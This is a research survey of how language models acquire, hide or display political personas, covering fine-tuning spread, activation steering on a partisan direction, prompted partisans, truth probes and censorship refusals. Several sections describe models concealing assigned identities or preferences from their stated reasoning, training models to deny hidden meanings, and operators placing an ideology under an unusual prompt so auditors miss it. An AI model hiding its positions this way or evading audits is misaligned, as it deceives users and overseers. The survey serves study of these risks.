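Research on models' internal states supports the same conclusion for misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe a feature inside GPT-4o that becomes more active after misaligned training and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Increasing its activity made the model behave worse. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. None of these researchers looked for the equivalent feature in a model with a political lean.

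Other findings fit less well:

- Models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right" over "left" and "starboard" over "port" slightly more often, even in questions about physical directions. A conservative has no reason to prefer starboard, so some of the spread may come from associations between words.
- The character isn't always coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, gave fine-tuned Qwen models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which they resembled. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned one. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, even though they also gave harmful answers. The persona selection model doesn't predict which models will do this.
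- *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations depend heavily on particular training sets, and doubts that they apply generally.

Weckauff and colleagues found that the second group of models behaved harmfully but described themselves as harmless. If political training had the same effect, it would change how a model answers political questions but not how it describes itself. The model could then deny holding a political position without any strategy to conceal it.

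### How much a developer can control the spread

The effect was weaker in Gemma-3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved it by −0.04 and on left-leaning economics by +0.09. Balanced economics moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data did. On this measure, the experiment confirms only the leftward effect. In a forced-choice test, however, right-leaning economics had nearly three times the effect of balanced economics.

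Graham and colleagues reduced the ideological shift by combining the 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model kept almost none (−0.02 on average), with a clear shift on only two subjects. GPT-4.1's original lean probably explains the difference, since GPT-4.1 wrote the generic answers.

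How strongly a model learns a behaviour also predicts how far it will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

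Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that misbehaves 50% of the time on the training subject does so 16% of the time on other subjects. If its rate on the training subject is 84%, its rate on other subjects is 31%, and at 98% it is 50%.

Changing the usual training settings moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope. Updating only the last few layers of the network reduced the slope for unsafe behaviour, so those models learned the behaviour on the training subject and spread less of it to other subjects, but it made no difference for flattery. Politics could follow either pattern. A developer could give a model a view on immigration without giving it a whole ideology if politics resembles unsafe advice, but it would be much harder to keep that view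 from spreading to other subjects if politics resembles flattery.

How widely a trained habit spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under different system prompts to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins in every answer. A habit spread more widely if the prompt was close to the model's default persona, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and tended not to spread if the prompt described an unusual character. Graham and colleagues trained with no system message, which would fit the wide spread they found. An operator who trained an ideology under an unusual prompt might get a model that expresses it only under that prompt, and an auditor who tested the model without the prompt could easily miss it.

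### Would the character speak in code?

If training selects a whole character, the model should adopt that character's way of speaking along with its opinions. Pretraining data includes politicians and forum users known for coded speech, so a model that takes on such a character could also learn to speak in code. But if the model takes on a stereotype, it may state its views openly to everyone.

The country-music model supports the second prediction, and so do the villains in Vetter and colleagues' web documents. Costa and Vicente found another sign of crude characters. They had models play 100 people and answer a questionnaire about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so much of the change came from fine-tuning of any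 kind. Extreme ratings also don't show that a model would write crudely, since a person can privately rate a statement 5 and still discuss it tactfully.

A simpler explanation for the country-music model's bluntness may be that its training answers were blunt. "Country every time" is a short, flat opinion, and so is its answer about Jewish people. The economics models were trained on dry academic prose and wrote about race in the same style. Another of Graham and colleagues' models was trained on advertisements for food supplements, which typically ended with an offer such as a bundle of products. When asked about landlords, it gave a radical answer that ended with a similar offer, "Want to join the housing reading group?"

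Manner does seem to carry over, as the first prediction requires. A model trained on guarded political prose might well write guarded prose about other political subjects. But guarded wording doesn't guarantee guarded claims. The economics models were trained on answers that were moderate in both, and only the wording reliably stayed moderate.

Tone may also affect how visible a model's lean is. Graham and colleagues had Claude rewrite the right-leaning economics answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot, keeping every argument unchanged. GPT-4.1 trained on these rewrites showed less lean in its open-ended answers than the academic version (−0.13 against −0.20). But when it had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, it chose the left-coded one only 33% of the time, compared with 42% for the academic version and 70% for the original GPT-4.1. It also scored well to the right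 of the academic version on the Political Compass.

The model with the milder prose made the more right-wing choices. A speaker whose views are stronger than their words would show roughly this pattern, and in this study a change of tone alone produced it. The comparison is weakened because the academic version often changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options, which pulls its average toward the middle. Mild wording with a political lean behind it is also only slant, rather than a coded position, unless some readers can recognise the position and others can't.

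An operator could try to train the concealment directly, by including examples in which the model denies any hidden meaning. Marks and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model learns to hide its system prompt by claiming not to know it. Because the claim is false, they expect the training to favour a character who is more willing to lie in general, and they recommend teaching the model to say that it can't share the prompt. By the same reasoning, training a model to falsely deny hidden meanings might make it less honest about matters unrelated to politics, which could expose the concealment.

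## Steering a political persona with prompts and internal activations

An operator can also change a model's politics without retraining it by describing a character in the prompt or by altering the model's activations while it runs. Prompting works on any chatbot, while activation steering requires access to the weights.

### Describing a character in the prompt

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models 200,000 short character descriptions, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. The models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass test as each character. The test places people on an economic axis from left (−10) to right (+10) and a social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

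Most characters leaned left-wing and libertarian, as earlier studies had found language models do. The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description. The table shows the average change for the two model families they tested at both sizes.

| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
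| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved all seven models in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label had less effect on the large models, probably because they started close to that position. It moved three of the four small models to the right on economics instead of the left. Rewording the prompt also moved a model's average position by 0.3 to 1.6 points, so some of the smaller shifts are no bigger than those rewording can produce.

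Among characters without a label, those connected with business also gave more pro-market answers than average, and those connected with history gave more left-wing ones. Some of the descriptions contained political hints, such as an interest in anarcho-syndicalism, so occupation may not explain the whole difference. But the models do seem to infer politics from a character's background. A prompt might therefore give a chatbot a political lean without containing any political words.

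In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detailed description of an ideology shifts a model's answers more than a short label does. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models either the name of an ideology or several sentences about its economic and social principles, in 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format. Detailed descriptions typically pushed the larger models' answers further toward the economic extremes, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics with no persona, +6.94 as a believer in laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist, a range that covers most of the scale.

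The models had trouble following one instruction, to be both left-wing and authoritarian. They gave left-wing economic answers, but only about 48% of their social answers were authoritarian, roughly what chance would produce. They almost never refused to answer. In one case, Gemma 3 27B used the persona's politics to reject a statement about racial superiority, appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It would probably have rejected the statement without the persona too.

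Another result is more relevant to unstated positions. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, its answers became milder but not much more neutral. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, compared with 71% before. On social statements, its strong answers fell from 57% to 26%, while its libertarian lean hardly changed.

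Neither study can show coded speech, because a questionnaire asks for explicit agreement or disagreement. In one experiment, Debevc and colleagues had models write a free-text answer before choosing an option, but they used the text to check the choice and didn't test how different readers would interpret it.

### How to find a partisan direction

Activation steering begins with a set of contrasting texts. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The method has six steps:

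1. Label each text. Tam labelled the tweets Republican or Democratic according to their authors' party.
2. Run the texts through the model and record its activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one represents a tweet's final token, a word or part of a word, as 4,096 numbers.
3. Find the direction that best separates the two groups. Tam trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, at every layer. A probe gives each of the 4,096 numbers a weight, and the weights together form a direction, ω.
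4. Choose a layer. The early layers barely distinguished the parties, and the signal became stable at about layer 14. Tam chose layer 18, where the direction was clear and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.
5. Change the activations while the model writes. Adding a multiple of ω to the internal state pushes the model toward the Republican side, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the Democratic side. To remove the partisan component instead, Tam subtracted the part of the state that lies along ω.
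6. Compare the model's answers to the same prompts with and without the change.

Tam also tried using the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in Anthropic's persona vectors, but it distinguished the parties much less well than the trained probe. Given one random Republican tweet and one random Democratic tweet, the difference in averages ranks them correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the probe.

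A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses in its writing, so the last two steps are necessary. Tam tested the direction on 150 prompts about contested issues such as health care and taxes, adding or subtracting it at 15% to 30% of the size of the internal state. This changed what the model wrote.

Removing the partisan component was less reliable. The model then wrote a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders, but still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that a model may represent partisanship along several directions, or reconstruct it in later layers.

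### What the steered text looks like

Tam published a handful of the completions.

| Prompt and strength | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would…" (15%) | Would be "more equitable and effective" | Would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Which US locations are best to move to? (15%) | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa |
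| What does the American Dream mean today? (15%) | Describes a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on the treatment of Black Americans | Describes an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour* about liberty |
| "Repealing Obamacare would…" (20%) | Quotes a Democrat who calls repeal "reckless" | Also opposes repeal, and cites medical charities |
| "Bernie Sanders represents…" (30%) | "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left" |

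Most of these outputs are openly partisan, even at the lowest strength. The lists of cities are an exception, because they express no political opinion and anyone who recommended Tulsa could point to its low cost of living. But the lists contain no hidden message for conservatives to recognise, so they are slanted rather than coded.

The answers about the American Dream are closer to an identifying dog whistle, because a conservative may recognise *The Federalist Radio Hour* as a program for people like them. But many liberals would recognise it too, and an answer that reads like a podcast advertisement is odd enough that it might attract attention.

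Steering also made the model invent quotations. It attributed the "nightmare for taxpayers" line to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, along with a made-up figure for the tax increase. Tam found no source for quotations like this, although the model usually chose people whose politics suited the steering direction. Someone who attributes a claim to a politician can later say they were only reporting it, but this deniability is weak here because a reader can check whether the quotation exists.

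Tam used different strengths for different prompts, so these examples don't form a scale from subtle to blunt, and the topic may explain more of the variation than the strength does. The direction didn't always control the model's opinion. The model opposed repealing Obamacare even when Tam steered it to the right. Tam chose the published examples and didn't count how many of the 150 prompts produced each kind of change.

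Studies of other traits found that steering a model's activations can make its text less coherent, especially at higher strengths. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested two small models and found that, as steering grew stronger, their text lost coherence sooner and more abruptly with an extreme persona than with a neutral one. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text, and was more often repetitive or disconnected. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found that uniform steering made text less coherent at higher strengths, while more selective methods disturbed the model less.

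Nobody appears to have gradually increased the steering strength on a single political prompt and recorded when slant becomes open partisanship and when the text breaks down. Coded speech could occur somewhere in between, but there are two reasons to doubt that changing the strength would produce it. First, members of Congress mostly tweet openly partisan messages, so a direction that separates their tweets by party should mainly capture open partisanship. Second, Tam broke the direction down into narrower components and found that several corresponded to familiar talking points, such as voting rights or complaints about the tax authorities.

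The other reason is that coded speech requires specific knowledge, such as a line from a hymn. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steering worked at least as well as prompting for general personality traits, but much worse for imitating particular public figures. Steering along one direction may give a model a conservative outlook without helping it choose a phrase that only certain conservatives will recognise.

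### Simulated partisans are stereotypes

Models that play partisans usually agree with their party about everything, which real people rarely do. Researchers call this caricature. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, then compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

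Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure. In its answers, members of the same party differed from one another less than half as much as real members did. But it answered all of a character's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform than those of the other models, which answered each question separately.

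*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found even larger differences. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5% and the highest simulated figure is about 67%.

The usual remedies for stereotyped characters are to ask for more variety, add a life story or increase the randomness of the model's choices. Bang and colleagues found that these changes mostly made each character less consistent. Real respondents usually gave the same answer when asked again ten days later, but characters played by a Qwen model with these remedies were only 33% to 59% as consistent. When the researchers forced the characters to answer consistently, the stereotypes returned.

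One prompting method gives each character a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some fixed disagreements with its party. In one Qwen test, this reduced the correlation between unrelated opinions from 1.73 to 1.10 times the human level, and the answers were nearly as consistent as people's. The simulated answers still differed from real answers more than two samples of real people's answers differed from each other, but the result suggests that a model can play a less predictable partisan if the prompt describes one.

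Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, provide further evidence that the prompt is partly to blame. They based characters on respondents to a US election survey and let them share posts and follow one another on a simulated Twitter. If a respondent had rated a politician or group at 90 or more out of 100, the prompt said that the character loved them. If the rating was 10 or less, it said that the character hated them. When the characters had full descriptions, those from the two parties separated almost completely. After the researchers removed a few explicitly partisan lines, the characters followed people from the other party nearly as often as real Twitter users do, although they still had an ideology.

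No version matched all the real-world measurements, and adding non-political interests didn't reduce the polarisation. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience causes this. A survey records what someone thinks about abortion but not how often they think about it. In a prompt, the same answer becomes a permanent instruction that may influence everything the character does. They cite evidence that even the instruction "You never talk about politics" can make politics more salient to a model.

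This would make coded speech difficult. A person who speaks in code has strong views but decides when to mention them, whereas a prompt that states those views strongly may lead the model to mention them too often. A model that takes the stereotypical conservative side on guns, taxes and climate change also reveals its politics to outsiders, even if it uses no code words. An outsider may not know the history of "cosmopolitan", but most people know what a stereotypical conservative thinks about those three issues.

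The evidence for this is indirect, because these surveys asked the models for their opinions, and a character with stereotyped opinions could still keep quiet about them when nobody asks. One result from the simulated Twitter suggests that a hidden persona can show in a character's behaviour without appearing in its public description of itself. Each character had a private description and a short public biography. Removing the partisan lines only from the biography had little effect on the network, since the private description still guided what the characters shared and whom they followed.

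### Arguing in character

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models could keep up a political persona in an argument. Four models that can run on a high-end personal computer played eight characters, from far left to far right, each with a set tone and style. They replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

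Each of the four models wrote two kinds of reply. The first answered the original post. The second answered the comment that the original poster had chosen as the most convincing, and for this the model saw both the post and the comment. One of the models, a Qwen model, also scored all the replies.

The characters were about equally consistent in both situations, typically scoring a little over 4 out of 5 on a combined measure of style, tone and political stance. Their ideology became stronger when they had an argument to answer. Among the far-left and far-right characters, the share of extreme replies rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

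An opponent therefore made these characters more explicit, when speaking in code requires being less so. But the characters differed widely. When answering a counter-argument, an aggressive and sarcastic far-right character gave extreme replies 94% to 97% of the time. A far-right character with an empathetic, analytical manner and instructions to remain neutral did so only 37% to 67% of the time. The manner an operator gives a character may affect how extreme its replies are as much as its ideology does.

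The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the calmer character was hinting at its views or had partly abandoned them. The ideology score was

0.6 × agreement with the persona's position + 0.3 × intensity + 0.1 × explicit signs of the ideology,

with the first two parts rated from 1 to 5 and the last either 0 or 1. A reply that matched the position perfectly in the mildest possible language, with no explicit signs, would score 3.3. An equally faithful but furious reply would score 4.6. By this measure, successful coded speech looks like a weaker ideology.

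The scores may also be unreliable, because the Qwen judge had written a quarter of the replies itself and no person checked its scoring. The models replied to stored copies of discussions, so nobody answered them and they never had to defend what they had written. The experiment therefore measured how they respond to disagreement once, not whether they can maintain a position through a long conversation.

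### Does the model treat the persona's claims as true?

A model that plays a partisan might change only what it says, or it might also change how it represents the facts internally. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims that people of the character's time believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

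A truth probe measured whether the model internally represented each claim as true. It works like Tam's partisan probe but learns from true and false statements instead of tweets. Describing the character in a prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as that character every time, but had little effect on what the model internally represented as true. The probe scored the character's own beliefs as somewhat less false than the comparison claims, but still outside the range of true statements.

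Training could have a larger effect. The researchers also challenged the model's false claims by saying that many experts disagreed, and asked it questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B on a truth scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

| Training | Shift toward true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
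|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer process designed to instil a character | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable to the others because it tests a misaligned model rather than a historical character and uses different claims. The shift in that row comes from claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, which did not appear in the medical training.

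A model with only the lightest training usually gave up its claim when challenged, but often stayed in character while doing so. If political personas behave similarly, a model given a short description of a far-right commentator might continue to sound like one while conceding the argument.

The measurements depend on whether the probe detects truth, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes don't do so reliably during role-play. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther and a conspiracy theorist, and tested whether probes could separate true answers from false ones under the same character prompt. A probe similar to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used scored only 0.61 on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several other probes mainly detected whether the model was following its instructions,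 so when it was told to play a flat-earther, they rated its false answers as honest.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so that it couldn't learn to detect obedience instead of truth. The probe scored 0.98. This result supports the conclusion that a model playing a character still distinguishes what its usual assistant persona would call true, though it weakens confidence in the earlier study's exact figures.

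One of their tests described a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. The new probe separated the correct answer from Nora's belief every time. A political version of this test would be harder to build because a belief that immigration should fall is a judgment about what ought to happen, not a claim with a definite answer. A probe trained on facts about cities and chemical symbols may have nothing to detect in such a judgment.

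## Slanted answers, hedging and declining to give a view

The personas in the steering experiments mostly stated their politics. A model can also leave a position unstated without using coded language, by subtly favouring one side, evading the subject, or openly declining to give a view. In each case, we need to know whether the answer reflects a position and whether its wording leaves that position deniable.

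### Hiding a party identity

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested concealment most directly in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or a radical version of either, and had it agree or disagree with the statements of the Political Compass test. A second version of the prompt also told the model never to mention this identity and to make its reasoning appear neutral.

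The table shows how much each identity raised the share of statements the model agreed with, and how often the model cited the identity in its written reasoning.

| Assigned identity | Rise in agreement | Identity cited | Rise when told to hide it | Identity cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical Republican | 32 points | 48% | 39 points | 0% |
| Republican | 19 points | 18% | 23 points | 0% |
| Democrat | 7 points | 67% | 15 points | 0% |
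| Radical Democrat | 11 points | 89% | 13 points | 0% |

The model obeyed the instruction completely and its reasoning showed no sign of a party, but its answers still shifted. With concealment, three of the four shifts were statistically significant and the fourth narrowly missed significance.

This is weaker evidence of a hidden position than it first appears, because the model hid its assigned identity but stated its positions outright every time it agreed or disagreed with a statement. The score also counts agreement with any statement, whichever side the statement favours. The Republican and Democrat identities both made the model agree more often, and the difference between them was not significant. So the identity changed the answers, but these figures don't show that the model answered like a Republican when it was assigned a Republican identity.

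GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, released in 2023. Each test was a single exchange, so nobody asked the model afterwards whether it had been answering for a party.

Gemma 3 27B, a newer model, also concealed preferences it had been given. Arcuschin and colleagues used its system prompt to tell it to favour or disfavour certain loan applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. In 34 of 40 tests, their method found that the preference had changed the decisions while the reasoning seldom or never cited it. In the other six, the checking model mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the preference. Concealing an instruction therefore seems easy for models, at least when they only have to produce a decision and a plausible explanation.

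### Reasons that models leave out

Models also leave out reasons when nobody tells them to, and this was the main finding of the study. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few of the applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.
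2. It rewrites each application in two versions, one with the factor and one without.
3. The model under test decides on both and explains its reasoning.
4. The researchers count a factor as unverbalised if it changes decisions significantly but the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it a serious concern in the rejection and saying in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the religion changed.

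Where gender or ethnicity affected decisions without being mentioned in the reasoning, the effect always favoured women or minority applicants. The method also found factors that similar earlier studies hadn't looked for. For example, both Gemma models were more likely to approve loan applications written in a formal tone. Many other factors that influenced decisions did appear in the reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such factors unusually often. It brought up one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, although sometimes only to call race irrelevant.

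The loan decisions are slanted, but the slant in any single decision is easy to deny because the debt ratio is a real reason to refuse a loan. A reader who sees only one application has no grounds for an accusation. Detecting the slant requires comparing thousands of matched decisions.

But the model may have no position to deny. A preference of 3.7 points could come from associations in the training data that the model can't report, and Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim that the omissions are deliberate. A loan decision also doesn't signal to any group of readers that the model is on their side. Slant is therefore evidence for only one of the five abilities, the ability to leave a position unstated.

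### Favourable when asked, hostile when triggered

An earlier study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), found models whose open and hidden attitudes were opposed. It adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two accents and judge the speaker. The researchers gave models a tweet in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its equivalent in standard American English. The prompt, which never mentioned race, continued with wording like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers measured the probability of each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

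They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked openly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all favourable words, such as "brilliant", but the words they associated most strongly with the dialect were all unfavourable. Across the models, these hidden associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

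The dialect also affected the models' decisions in invented court cases where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants already described as murderers, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard English.

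Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have widened the gap between openly expressed and hidden stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the openly expressed stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the hidden ones rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. The researchers compare this to the shift from open to covert racism after the civil rights movement, which Mendelberg also used to explain coded appeals.

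The main objection is that the paired tweets in the study's stricter comparison differ in more than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined these pairs and found that the crowd workers who wrote the standard English versions had often made them more formal as well. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation, so a model might judge its writer more harshly because of the swearing rather than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues also question how much a made-up murder trial reveals about real uses of chatbots.

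Hofmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They found that individual grammatical features of the dialect, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", triggered the stereotypes too, and that neither other dialects nor misspelled text could explain the whole effect. Later studies also point to dialect itself:

- Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote new pairs of texts with identical content and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by about 30 percentage points on average.
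- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checked whether differences introduced in translation explained the results of six models. It kept only posts for which two African American English versions got the same label, and 82% to 95% of the disagreement with the standard English version remained.
- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten open models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse tenants, neighbours and roommates. Nigerian Standard English, which shares Pidgin's nationality but has more prestige, did better than standard American English when the prompt was about tenants and worse as the relationship became closer.

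Törnberg's other experiment shows how an audit could miss this. When the texts signalled ethnicity with a first name instead of a dialect, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers had corrected the form of bias that auditors test for most often, but the experiment didn't examine how the models were trained.

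In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model which dialect it was reading increased the bias, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that the bias disappeared when they mentioned African Americans openly. The newer finding makes it harder to describe the effect as a hidden attitude toward a group. The two results may still be compatible, because a model could have learned to speak well of African Americans without learning to speak well of their dialect. But explicit labels don't reliably remove the bias.

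The second study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, including Hofmann, 2026), signalled users' race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. If a model had one attitude toward Black users, all four signals should change its answers in similar ways. The effects of different lists of Black names correlated at 0.99, but the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other signals at only about 0.49. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others worked against them. The models seem to respond more to particular features of language than to a stable idea of who the user is.

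A follow-up question would not reveal a hidden prejudice of this kind. If asked what it thinks of African Americans, the model would give a favourable answer, and nothing suggests that this answer is a strategy. The prejudice is therefore a poor example of a deniable position, because a speaker who holds one knows what they are denying. But it is strong evidence for the narrower claim that we cannot predict how a model will treat members of a group from its stated view of that group.

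### Political lean that depends on the language

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, made a similar comparison for politics. They gave eight models the Political Compass test in English with instructions to answer as, for example, a French-speaking person, and then in French with no persona. They call the effect of the persona an explicit stereotype and the effect of the language an implicit one.

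All eight models leaned left and libertarian to begin with. The table shows three of the shifts, on a scale from −1 (most left-wing or libertarian) to +1 (most right-wing or authoritarian).

| Model and language | Told to answer as a speaker: economic | Social | Asked in the language: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, French | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Czech | +0.15 | −0.14 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
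| GPT-4.1 mini, Czech | +0.26 | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.57 |

The language often had more effect than the persona, but Llama 4 moved further to the right on economics when given the persona of an Italian speaker (+0.38) than when it answered in Italian (+0.27). For most models the two shifts went in the same direction, which Löhr and colleagues take as a sign that the models have some awareness of their own biases.

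"Stereotype" may be the wrong word for the second measurement. A model that answers in Czech draws on Czech text, and its answers could reflect the opinions in that text rather than a stereotype of what Czechs think. Small differences in translation could also affect the answers. Whatever the cause, the model agrees or disagrees openly in every language, so the result shows an inconsistent position more than a concealed one. The inconsistency is visible to someone who compares answers in two languages, but a person who uses only one has no reason to suspect it.

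### Refusal and official language in Chinese models

Chinese models are the best-documented case of political evasion. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Developers therefore have a reason to make their models evasive, whatever the models "believe".

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models will help with information operations. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on benign political claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China, which were of a kind found in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3's compliance rate fell by 64 points between the same two groups of requests. Ten of the nineteen models showed drops of less than 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

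Some of these refusals come from a provider's content filter rather than the model. Moonshot, Kimi's provider, used one to block 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. Running the weights elsewhere would avoid such a filter, but not a restriction the model learned in training.

To study what triggers refusal, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in place: Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the cities were Chinese. A model that was merely cautious about politics would have refused all three versions at similar rates.

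They also varied whether the request involved organising other people and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising had the larger effect, and Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that the authorities tolerate much criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. The pattern is also good evidence that the refusals aren't partisan, since a model that favoured the government would be expected to help its supporters organise.

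The comparison between countries is less certain. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But when the researchers reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments produced a gap at least as large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

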